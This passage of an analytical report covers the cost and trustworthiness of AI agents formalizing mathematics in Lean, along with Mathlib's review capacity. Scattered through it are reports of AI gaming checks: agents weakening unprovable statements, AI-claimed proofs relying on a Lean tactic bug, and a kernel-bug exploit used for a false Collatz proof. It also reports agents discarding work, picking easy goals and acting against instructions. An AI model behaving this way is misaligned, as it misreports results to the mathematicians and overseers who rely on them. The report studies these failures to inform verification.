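| 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
| Paper by Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher | Not given | 381,000 |

The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem is a famous 1982 result about fluid flow in three dimensions. It establishes that the points in space and time where a suitable solution of the Navier–Stokes equations could break down form a set too small to contain a curve. The paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol responds to OpenAI's September blow-up result by showing that the smooth outside force in that construction can't be replaced by an analytic one, a stricter kind of smoothness. Armstrong and his collaborators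 had a formal proof of the paper's result within weeks.

In Armstrong's method, one capable AI agent, the orchestrator, manages many cheaper ones. He puts the relevant papers in a folder, preferably including several different proofs of the theorem. One agent looks for the proof easiest to formalize, a second checks its findings, and a third writes a detailed outline.

The orchestrator then turns the outline into a dependency graph. It has the most important statements written in Lean and "freezes" them, so that an agent can't weaken a statement it fails to prove.

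Up to twelve worker agents then write the proofs. Most of the work goes to very cheap models. Armstrong says that one of them, GPT-6 Luna, gets about 80% of it right, and that stronger models fix the rest. Mid-priced models do the audits, and the orchestrator can assign the hardest steps to a better model.

Armstrong has several subscriptions from both Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't say how many. Even ten would cost $2,000 a month, or less than $300 for each of the seven projects. This leaves out the server he runs the agents on and anything his collaborators paid for. Subscriptions also have a flat price, so they may cost less than the same tokens at list prices.

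These results may not apply to an average paper. Armstrong chose the projects, and at least four of the seven are his own papers. He could tell quickly whether a formal statement matched the original, while somebody checking a stranger's paper would need much longer. He also had experience, having spent part of the spring formalizing a large piece of the theory of partial differential equations with Julia Kempe.

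The November 2026 guide by Liehr and colleagues has a basic set of prompts for papers that are under 150 pages and "self-contained" apart from Mathlib, meaning that every result the proof uses must be either proved in the paper or already in Mathlib. Armstrong's paper, at 145 pages, is just under the page limit.

For most papers, the second condition will be harder to meet. If a paper cites theorems that Mathlib lacks, the author has to pay to formalize those too or assume them as axioms.

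The guide also shows that setting up a project quickly became less work. When Liehr and colleagues started formalizing their papers in February and March, they had to design their own workflows and connect special tools. By November this was largely unnecessary. They still taught their colleagues to read Lean, using a game in which an AI model wrote one correct Lean version of a theorem and one with a subtle error, and players had to find the error.

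Other people have had similar results by pooling subscriptions on Prove2Me. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. It took three days. *Prove2Me* lists four other projects from June and July 2026 and prices them at $200 for each person who took part:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Days | Cost |
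|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on reconstructing a matrix from a few entries | 81,000 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (complexity theory) | 55,000 | 8 | $400 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 13 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 7 | $200 |

The platform is open to anyone with an AI agent, and DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, counted 186 projects there in September.

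### What textbooks cost

Textbook projects help check these figures because some of them report every token used. They also include failures, which reports of individual successes tend to leave out.

The cheapest formalization project was also one of the first. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) describes how a single AI agent formalized much of the general topology in a standard textbook by Munkres. The agent wrote about 130,000 lines between 22 December and 4 January, using half a month of a $200 subscription. Urban used a little-known proof assistant called Megalodon instead of Lean.

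Whenever the agent's screen had not changed for a minute, a simple script sent it the same short prompt to reread its instructions and keep working. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times. The agent still needed supervision. It once threw away 9,000 lines of useful work, and Urban then added a rule against doing so. The formalization of the book was unfinished when he wrote his report.

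A follow-up project did finish it in the proof assistant Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 806 results with no gaps after 24 active days. About 83% of the interaction with the AI agent was automatic. People intervened mostly to correct recurring faults, such as the agent choosing only the easy goals.

Gloeckle and colleagues, a team centred on Meta, used AI agents to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, with more than 500 pages, in one week. The agents formalized all 340 target definitions and theorems in Lean, with complete proofs. The team estimates the cost at about $100,000, or $200 per page. It would have been $430,000 without caching, a discount for text that a model has recently processed.

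Much of that money was wasted. Only about a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose work made it into the shared code. More than half went to agents that never resumed after the team restarted the system, often because of technical faults. Some agents also tried to prove cited theorems and exercises, against instructions. Gloeckle and colleagues expected fixing such problems to make the process three to ten times cheaper, even with the same models.

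The same group's next project offers a partial test of that prediction. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used a reorganized system on 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes. It formalized 2,855 of 4,007 statements, or 71%. They report tokens rather than dollars, weighting each kind of token by its usual price relative to ordinary input. The cost of the previous project implies a price of about $5 per million input tokens. If their newer model cost the same, the 26 sources cost about $916,000 in total:

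| Source | Pages | Statements formalized | Estimated cost | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis | 176 | 94% | $2,800 | $16 |
| Real analysis | 92 | 99% | $2,900 | $32 |
| Elliptic curves | 306 | 59% | $55,000 | $181 |
| Algebraic topology | 109 | 64% | $52,000 | $474 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 161 | 40% | $227,000 | $1,409 |
| All 26 sources | About 4,090 | 71% | $916,000 | $224 |

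The average cost per page is slightly higher than the first project's $200, so the savings didn't show up overall. But the books were different, and many were probably harder. The fairest comparison is with another text on algebraic combinatorics, which cost about $195 per formalized statement. That is a third less than the first project's cost of about $300, but well short of a threefold reduction.

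The variation between subjects matters more than the average cost. A page on Lie groups cost about 90 times as much as a page of functional analysis, and the agents formalized only 40% of the statements in the Lie groups notes. Mathlib already covers introductory analysis well, but it lacks much of the theory those notes use. Rammal and colleagues stopped work on each book once further successes became extremely expensive, so the remaining 29% of statements overall would cost much more per statement than the first 71% did.

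These projects used models from late 2025 and early 2026. By summer, two people with subscriptions could produce 151,000 lines from the bandit algorithms textbook for $400, whereas Meta had paid $100,000 for 130,000 lines. The comparison exaggerates the progress because the $400 is a flat subscription price and the $100,000 is based on metered tokens. The books also differ, and Prove2Me's creators can't tell how much of the saving comes from better models and how much from their platform. Even so, the spring figures are probably too high for an easy paper today.

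### A year of mathematics papers

I use these results to roughly estimate what it would cost to formalize every new mathematics paper for a year. Mathematicians post tens of thousands of papers a year on arXiv, where most of them share new work. The table uses round numbers that I chose, 50,000 papers with an average length of 30 pages.

| Case | Assumption about each paper | Cost per paper | Cost for 50,000 papers |
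|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One month of one subscription | $200 | $10 million |
| Middle | $500 per attempt, and half of all attempts fail | $1,000 | $50 million |
| High | 30 pages at $200 per page | $6,000 | $300 million |

The low case assumes that every paper is like the ones people have chosen to formalize so far. It isn't absurdly low, since the Paper2Lean pipeline used about 110 million tokens per optimization paper, which would cost around $130 at the average price per token in Meta's first textbook project.

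The middle case starts from the typical cost of recent successful projects, $200 to $600, and allows for failures. The high case uses the textbook rate from the spring and assumes no savings since then.

Some papers would cost far more than $6,000. At the rate for the notes on Lie groups, a 30-page paper would cost about $42,000. If one paper in ten were that expensive, those 5,000 papers alone would cost $210 million. All three cases also assume that every paper can be formalized, which isn't true yet. More money would not have helped the LeanMarathon run that replaced number fields with an empty placeholder.

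My best guess is between the middle and high cases, because most papers depend on theory that Mathlib lacks. That part of the cost should fall as people formalize the background. Gloeckle and colleagues think stating most modern theorems would require 1,000 to 10,000 formalized textbooks. At about $35,000 each, the average for the 26 sources, the total would be $35 million to $350 million. This would be a one-time expense, but would still leave the hardest statements in each book unformalized.

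If each paper took two days, about 275 setups like Armstrong's could formalize 50,000 papers in a year, so time is less of a problem than it might seem.

At the same prices, formalizing the 432 papers in OpenAI's October release that had no Lean code would cost about $86,000 in the low case, $432,000 in the middle case and $2.6 million in the high case. OpenAI could afford any of these, so money alone probably doesn't explain the missing Lean code. But in the middle case, formalizing a paper would cost about $1,000, at least as much as finding its result did. Leech and colleagues estimated that finding the average result in the release cost $100 to $1,000.

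### Costs that token prices leave out

Compiling a finished proof is cheap, even when the proof is very large. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or at most 563 core-hours. At five cents per core-hour, the build costs about $28.

Memory is harder to get, since that build needs a machine with 512 gigabytes. Agents also compile their code repeatedly as they work. Armstrong warns that one or two large projects can slow even a server with many processors, so a mathematician with only a laptop would have to run fewer agents and wait longer.

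Keeping a proof up to date can take more work than checking it once. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and old code often stops compiling. In the Fermat proof, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files (19%) needed individual repairs when Anthropic moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can keep using the old versions of Lean and Mathlib, but combining the proof with newer work requires the repairs.

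Preparing the text can also take human labour. For *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, people converted the textbook's diagrams and proof trees to plain text by hand so the agents could read them. They also marked definitions and assumptions that the book mentions only in passing. Papers full of pictures, which are common in topology, would probably need similar preparation.

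The statement audit is likely to be the largest extra cost. If an expert takes five hours per paper at $100 an hour, the audit adds $500 per paper, half the token cost in the middle case and two and a half times the token cost in the low case. For 50,000 papers, that is $25 million and 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 156 people. The five hours are a guess, and papers that need many new definitions would take longer.

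Authors could do much of this work themselves. Prove2Me is meant to make it easier for those who can't read Lean. A separate AI agent, which sees only the Lean code, translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics. The person in charge of the project compares each translation with the original statement and has to confirm each one individually. This saves time, but the person then relies on the agent to translate correctly.

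An AI-written paper may have no author who knows what the theorem should say. Somebody has to understand the paper before they can audit it, and falling token prices don't reduce that work.

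## If the formal proof compiles, is the paper's result right?

If a paper's Lean code compiles, passes a few automatic checks and states the right theorem, the paper's main theorem is almost certainly true. A person still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. The paper's written proof can still be wrong, because Lean checks only the code.

### Four questions about a Lean repository

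In November 2026 Buzzard set out on Xena four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially code from an AI system:

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper? | A person who knows the mathematics and can read Lean |
| Does the code compile? | Lean, on a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Comparator and a check of the axioms |
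| Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Independent kernels |

Buzzard thinks a mathematician who knows Lean can usually answer the first question easily. The exceptions are statements that rest on thousands of lines of new definitions, like those of the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups. Answering the second question carries a small risk, since AI-generated code could in theory delete files while it compiles. Buzzard therefore ran Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer.

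More automatic checking doesn't help with the first question. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with a doctored version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simplified version looks like this:

```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
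    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The last condition therefore doesn't require p + q to equal n, as it seems to, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 up. Karazoupis's proof passed six kernel checks. When he tested 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right total only for 6. He made this error on purpose, but people and AI systems also make it by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several problems in two Lean benchmarks where subtraction had silently changed the meaning.

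Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small trial of all four questions. The AI agents that write the Artificial Wasteland website applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that the pages said they avoided. The agents found the most errors with the first question, which revealed 13 sentences on the website that claimed more than the Lean files prove. That count is rough because AI agents also did the reading.

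### What the automatic checks do

Running comparator answers the third question. The user writes a short settings file that names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms, which in the example from Lean's package index are the three standard ones. Comparator then checks the finished proof in a separate process to guard against malicious metaprograms. Metaprograms are programs that run inside Lean while it compiles a file. Tactics are metaprograms and are normally harmless, but a malicious one can tamper with the copy of Lean it runs in. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel bug that could be exploited only through such tampering. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug did not affect people who used comparator.

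The limit on axioms also blocks `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by compiling and running a program. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have produced proofs of `False`, the proposition that is never true and from which anything can be proved.

A list of the axioms a proof uses can be accurate but misleading. Artificial Wasteland's agents found a one-line theorem that uses two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35 and all three under Lean 4.36, although nobody had edited the file. The new version of Lean used a different library proof for one step. This doesn't matter to most mathematicians, who accept all three axioms, but it would matter to someone who had advertised a proof without the axiom of choice.

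These checks are necessary because the editor can mark an invalid proof as successful. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in the function Lean uses to cut up strings of text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was outside the kernel and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

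An earlier bug of this type did affect published results. Before version 4.20, a tactic called `apply?` could report success without giving the kernel a theorem to check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, relied on this bug. They expect AI systems trained by trial and error to find and exploit any such loophole that earns a reward.

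Answering the fourth question requires a second kernel. The main independent one is Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a new command, `lake check --paranoid`, which exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with the official kernel and four others: Nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. These four aren't fully independent checks, because lean4lean closely follows the design of the official kernel and con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust.

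Con-leche is unusual because it comes with a proof that its method is sound. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche could accept a proof of `False` only if that set theory were contradictory. This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof happened to rely on it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner made the Rust version, which uses a different compiler that is unlikely to have the same ones.

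Readers might also worry about Lean's logic, as distinct from its software. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn set theory. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates between the two. Standard set theory can be encoded in a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory can be encoded in set theory with the added assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. Anyone who accepts that assumption has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

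Con-leche can check Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so speed isn't a problem at that scale. In October, de Moura warned that external kernels did not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which has over 50 million lines. But Breitner recounts that people turned to con-leche in November to check the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of Nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

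Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the bug to how the kernel handled "nested" definitions, in which a new type appears inside an existing one. For example, a tree can be defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel first rewrites such a definition in a simpler form. If the existing type had a parameter that it never used, the rewriting dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it. By putting a meaningless expression there, someone could prove `False`, and then any theorem.

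Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, checks those parameters itself. An attacker had to use a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. Running comparator with only the official kernel didn't protect against this, because the export preserved the faulty definition and the kernel in the separate process had the same bug.

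Nanoda did check the parameters, but the old copy had an unrelated bug. The Collatz proof exploited both bugs. The one place that the official kernel didn't check contained an expression that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week by then, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and a corrected version came out the same day. In his postmortem, de Moura names no genuine theorem whose proof depended on the bug and describes no search for one. Such a theorem is unlikely to exist, though, because ordinary code could not trigger the bug. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked.

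In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proofs partly so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson considers this a heavy burden with little benefit, and he blames the same design for putting so much machinery into the kernel.

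Some evidence against him came two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reported that Nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came to light through deliberate attacks, not from false theorems that anyone had believed, so Paulson may still be right about proofs published in good faith. But they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses, provided people keep both up to date.

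### How often the statement is wrong

The best measurement of fidelity in complete, compiling code comes from *Paper2Lean*, which formalized 20 papers on optimization. The system first turns a paper into a list of definitions, lemmas and theorems. For each item, one AI agent writes a Lean statement, a second compares it with the paper and a third makes repairs. Other agents then write the proofs. They normally cannot change the statements, but after repeated failures they may add an assumption that seems to be missing.

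After all 20 projects had compiled with no `sorry`, four optimization experts, all experienced with Lean, compared the formal statements with the papers, two to a paper. They judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 were spread over seven papers.

The team's results for each paper give slightly different totals, though the difference hardly matters. They add up to 497 items, of which 24 are unfaithful, so 95.2% are faithful. There are exactly 494 Lean files, and three of the papers have one more item than they have files, so the team probably used the number of files as the number of items.

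More importantly, the errors are concentrated in a few papers. Two papers have six each, a third has five and a fourth has four. Seven of the 20 papers have at least one wrong statement, and in the worst paper a quarter of the statements are wrong. The team doesn't report how many of the errors are in main theorems.

One of the errors is in a remark about a path x(t) that moves towards the minimum of a function Φ. The remark claims that if Φ has a certain helpful property, called the Kadec–Klee property, then the path converges in a strong sense. Stripped of detail, the Lean version was this:

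```
theorem remark (h : KadecKlee Φ) : KadecKlee Φ := h
```

The formal statement is that if Φ has the property, then Φ has the property, with no mention of the path. The checking agent had approved this statement, and the kernel correctly accepted the proof.

The team also gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable added assumptions. The acceptable ones concern a theorem about an algorithm that approaches the solution of an equation step by step. Paper2Lean's agents added the assumptions that a solution exists and that the distance between successive steps shrinks to zero. The printed theorem includes neither, but its proof begins by choosing a solution and later uses the shrinking distance "by hypothesis". The reviewers concluded that the authors had meant to assume both.

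This verdict is fair to the authors but a little generous to the paper, because nobody has shown that the shrinking distance follows from the assumptions in the printed theorem. A mathematician who cited the theorem without reading the proof could apply it where it fails. In this study, "faithful" therefore means that the Lean statement matches what the authors meant, even if they wrote something different.

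The unacceptable case is a theorem that the speed of an object slowed by friction never increases and falls to zero faster than 1/t, where t is time. Paper2Lean's version assumed, among other things, that the velocity tends to zero, which the paper derives from its other assumptions. It also assumed a rule for the motion with several convenient properties, whereas the paper constructs this rule and proves the properties.

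The paper starts from an assumption A, proves B, and uses B to prove C. The Lean theorem is that A and B together imply C. This is true, and the kernel accepts it, but it is weaker than the claim that A implies C. Anyone using the Lean theorem would first have to prove B. In the acceptable case, by contrast, the authors relied on the extra assumptions without proving them.

The experts corrected every error they found before releasing the code. The error rate before correction is a better guide to AI-written papers, most of which won't get two expert reviewers, but it probably understates the problem. All 20 papers are from one narrow area of optimization, and 11 have Felipe Alvarez or Hedy Attouch as an author. Before starting on the papers, the team built a supporting library of 48,005 lines, largely by having AI agents formalize part of a textbook. All but one of the papers use it. The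 agents therefore had many of the basic definitions ready, and a wrong definition does more damage than a wrong lemma. A new paper in a field with no such library would probably be formalized less accurately.

### When the Lean proof isn't the written proof

Even if every formal statement matched the paper's, the paper's arguments connecting those statements would remain unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up with the Lean version and found that the two diverge.

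Their main example is a lemma about a function F that repeats in two directions, like a pattern on wallpaper. N stands for taking the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses it. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m ever reach. The paper and the Lean code then bound N⁻¹F as follows, where C and K are constants that may depend on m:

- **Paper:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
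- **Lean:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F and the Lean code needs five. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Each extra bounded derivative of F makes the wave at frequency k smaller by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and applying N⁻¹ can undo one of these factors. With four extra derivatives, three factors remain, which is enough because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all frequencies is finite. In two dimensions, any power above 2 gives a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a lemma for the fourth power instead, so it needs a fifth derivative.

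The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's, but it is enough to prove the main theorem because F has derivatives of every order, including the fifth. By the calculation above, the paper's bound looks right too. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

Their second example is a bound on pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions are identical. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and it has a different proof.

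Such mismatches are to be expected, because nothing rewards an AI agent for following the written argument as long as Lean accepts the proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to check the translation and compare it with the original.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem has no general solution. Their theorem is that faithful translation of mathematical text would be impossible even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

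The difficulty comes from ambiguity, because the meaning of a passage can depend on a mathematical fact. Suppose a paper defines n as the number of steps a certain program takes to stop. This defines a number only if the program stops. To always determine whether such definitions make sense, a translator would have to solve the halting problem. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" lead to harder problems.

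This worst-case result rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't tell us how often a translator will be wrong about ordinary papers. Similarly, programmers can see that a loop that counts to ten will stop, despite Turing's theorem. Mathematicians rarely write definitions whose meaning depends on an unsolved problem. When they do, a human referee has the same difficulty, and an AI system can flag the passage and ask the author. Counts like Paper2Lean's are much better evidence about error rates.

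Bastounis and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. They accept that the Lean code shows that the main result is correct, but they want referees to examine the written proof as they would any other. For example, a mathematician who uses the lemma with four derivatives in another paper can rely only on the written argument.

Other mathematicians want more than a correct theorem. Benjamin Friedman, a researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. But mathematicians already accept many published theorems on the authority of referees, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check. His objection is a more persuasive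 reason to want readable proofs than to doubt formal ones.

### What an auditor looks for, and how long it takes

Added assumptions are only one way for a Lean statement to go wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues catalogue several others that the kernel can't detect:

- **Contradictory assumptions.** One benchmark problem asked about the smallest period of a repeating sequence, and its Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. But the code also counted 0 as a period, so no sequence could meet the requirement, and any conclusion followed.
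- **Missing parts.** A problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the second part.
- **Lean's conventions.** Lean gives every division an answer, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula that makes no sense on paper can therefore have a value in Lean, and a theorem about it may be true for the wrong reason.

Software can find some of these errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers, which confirmed 398 faults in existing benchmarks, also try to prove that each subtraction of natural numbers can't give a result below zero, and issue a warning when they fail. Including such warnings, the checkers produced 4,833 findings on about 10,000 problems. Many of the warnings may be harmless, so a person has to sort through them. The checkers also can't detect when an assumption is something the paper was supposed to prove.

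Nobody seems to have measured how many hours a statement audit takes. Bastounis and colleagues call their comparison of the two Navier–Stokes proofs highly time-consuming, but they were comparing arguments as well as statements. Liehr and colleagues say authors must make sure the Lean theorem is the one they intended, but don't estimate how long that takes.

In the Paper2Lean review, two experts read each of the 497 items, for a total of 994 readings. If each reading took ten minutes, which is a guess, the review took about 166 hours, or just over eight hours per paper. Auditing only the headline theorem would take much less time if its definitions were already in Mathlib. At the five hours per paper assumed earlier for the cost estimates, auditing the roughly 252 OpenAI papers whose Lean code covers the main result would take 1,260 hours, about nine months of full-time work for one person.

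AI systems might reduce this work. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both of their Navier–Stokes examples, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, with page and line numbers. But their prompts named the lemma or the bound and said they suspected a bad translation. The model may do much worse when nobody tells it where to look, and telling it to expect an error may also produce false alarms.

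## Can the shared library grow fast enough, and should machine-written code go into it?

Mathlib grows by roughly half a million lines a year. By one estimate, current research needs a library at least ten times Mathlib's late-2024 size, which would take about 25 years to reach at the current pace. AI agents can write that much Lean in weeks. But Mathlib's maintainers want code that other people can build on, and most AI-written code doesn't qualify.

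### How fast Mathlib is growing

Lean Community's *2021* gives Mathlib's totals for the end of 2020 and 2021. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced the two-millionth line, and Lean Community's *Mathlib statistics* has an undated count from some time before February 2026. The latest figures come from Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, except for the line count, which is from Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*

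| Date | Lines | Definitions | Theorems | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 455,152 | 15,437 | 44,038 | 132 |
| End of 2021 | 745,259 | 24,861 | 72,847 | 209 |
| October 2025 | 2 million | Not given | Not given | Over 500 |
| Undated | Not given | 107,386 | 220,675 | 588 |
| August–September 2026 | About 2.5 million | 135,000 | 285,000 | 770 |

Since 2021, the number of definitions in Mathlib has grown more than fivefold and the number of lines a little over threefold. Lean generates many of the definitions automatically, and Mathlib moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4 during that time, so the definition counts may not be comparable. Line counts are probably a better guide to the library's growth, although about a third of the lines are comments or blank.

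Mathlib gained about 290,000 lines in 2021. It then averaged about 330,000 a year until October 2025, and gained 500,000 in the next eleven months, a rate of 545,000 a year.

In December 2024, Myers (2024), in *Is Autoformalization needed?*, described the goal as a Mathlib that contains most of what current research depends on. He thought the library would have to become 10 or 100 times larger, though he added that he wasn't expressing confidence in a particular estimate. Judging by the totals before and after, Mathlib had about 1.6 million lines at the time, so his range is 16 million to 160 million. Starting from 2.5 million lines, the wait depends mostly on whether growth is steady or compounds:

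| Target | Steady growth of 545,000 lines a year | Compound growth of 28% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million lines (10 times) | 25 years | 7½ years |
| 160 million lines (100 times) | 290 years | 17 years |

People who tracked Mathlib's size used to see linear growth. Commelin (2021), in *mathlib growth*, noted that the number of contributors was rising but the number of lines added per month wasn't, perhaps because an old contributor stopped for every new one who started. Mennicken (2024), in *Plots of mathlib4 and lean4 lines of code over time*, also found a fairly constant rate. In the same discussion as Myers, Kim Morrison doubted that Mathlib was growing exponentially and did not want to wait 50 years for even a tenfold increase, which is about how long it would have taken at the 2021 pace.

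The past year looks more like compound growth, but this impression depends on two rounded totals. If Mathlib had 2.4 million lines in September instead of 2.5 million, the growth rate would be 22% rather than 28%. For compound growth to continue, the number of reviewers would have to grow along with the code, or reviewers would have to work much faster.

### Who reviews the code

To add code to Mathlib, a contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and comment on. Anyone may review it, but only a maintainer can give final approval. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers in January 2025, and there were still 28 in August 2026. In that time, the library grew by roughly half, while the number of official reviewers, apparently including the maintainers, grew from 49 to 60.

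Mathlib had 1,065 open pull requests in September 2024 (*Mathlib review and triage dashboard*, 2024) and just under 2,000 a year later, most of which were not waiting for a reviewer. In its plan for the year from October 2025, the Mathlib Initiative, a philanthropic programme that supports the library, put the review backlog at about 300 pull requests, with a median wait of around two weeks. It considered this backlog the main limit on Mathlib's growth, and planned to set up a professional editorial team and get 90% of reviews done within a week by September 2026.

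A backlog of 300 pull requests and a wait of two weeks imply about 150 reviews a week. Rothgang advises contributors to work up to pull requests of 100 to 200 lines. Armstrong's formalization of his 145-page paper with Vicol has 270,000 lines, enough for 1,350 pull requests of 200 lines. At that rate, reviewing them would take all of Mathlib's reviewers nine weeks, even if they never asked for a change. Much of the code would be too specialized for Mathlib, but the general parts of a few such papers would be enough to fill the queue.

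Mathlib allows AI-written code, but Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires contributors to name the AI tools they used, explain how they used them, and understand and vouch for every line. The guide warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards, and that bringing it up to standard required the ability to write Lean by hand. It asks people who don't want to learn to do that not to contribute, because they would create more work for the maintainers than they save.

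The disclosure rule goes back to a September 2025 discussion. Rothgang (2025) argued in a policy proposal that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so he reviews their code differently. By August 2026 the project also labelled AI-generated pull requests and banned AI-written comments, and its members were discussing further changes. Rothgang worries that well-meant AI-generated contributions will burn out the reviewers.

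The maintainers are strict partly because they agree to look after accepted code indefinitely. When a change to Lean or another part of Mathlib breaks that code, they have to make sure somebody repairs it. Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* sums this up as "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point".

More reviewers wouldn't remove all the delay. In the discussion with Myers, Oliver Nash wrote that the slowest part of writing for Mathlib, at least for him, was reworking the mathematics. A library author wants definitions that will suit everyone's purposes, whereas a textbook author picks them to suit the book's. Myers added that a library needs many small lemmas that textbooks omit as too obvious. One of his projects led to more than 30 such additions before he had submitted any of its new definitions.

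AI systems might eventually take over some of the reviewing. *MathlibPR*, a 2026 benchmark by Xie, Liu and Zhang, uses Mathlib's past pull requests to test whether language models can identify which ones are ready to merge.

### What sharing saves

A simple model shows why a shared library is worth this much trouble. Let P be the cost of formalizing a paper's own proof, M the cost of the missing infrastructure beneath it, and n the number of papers that share that infrastructure. Then:

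cost per paper = P + M/n

OpenAI's result on unit distances in the plane lets us estimate P and M. The new argument is short, but it depends on class field theory, a deep part of algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacked. According to Asher, a version that assumes two of that theory's theorems as axioms takes about 33,000 lines, and a version with no axioms beyond Lean's own takes about 1.2 million. If we use lines as a proxy for effort, P is about 33,000 and M is about 1,167,000.

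| Papers sharing the infrastructure | Lines per paper |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200,000 |
| 5 | 266,000 |
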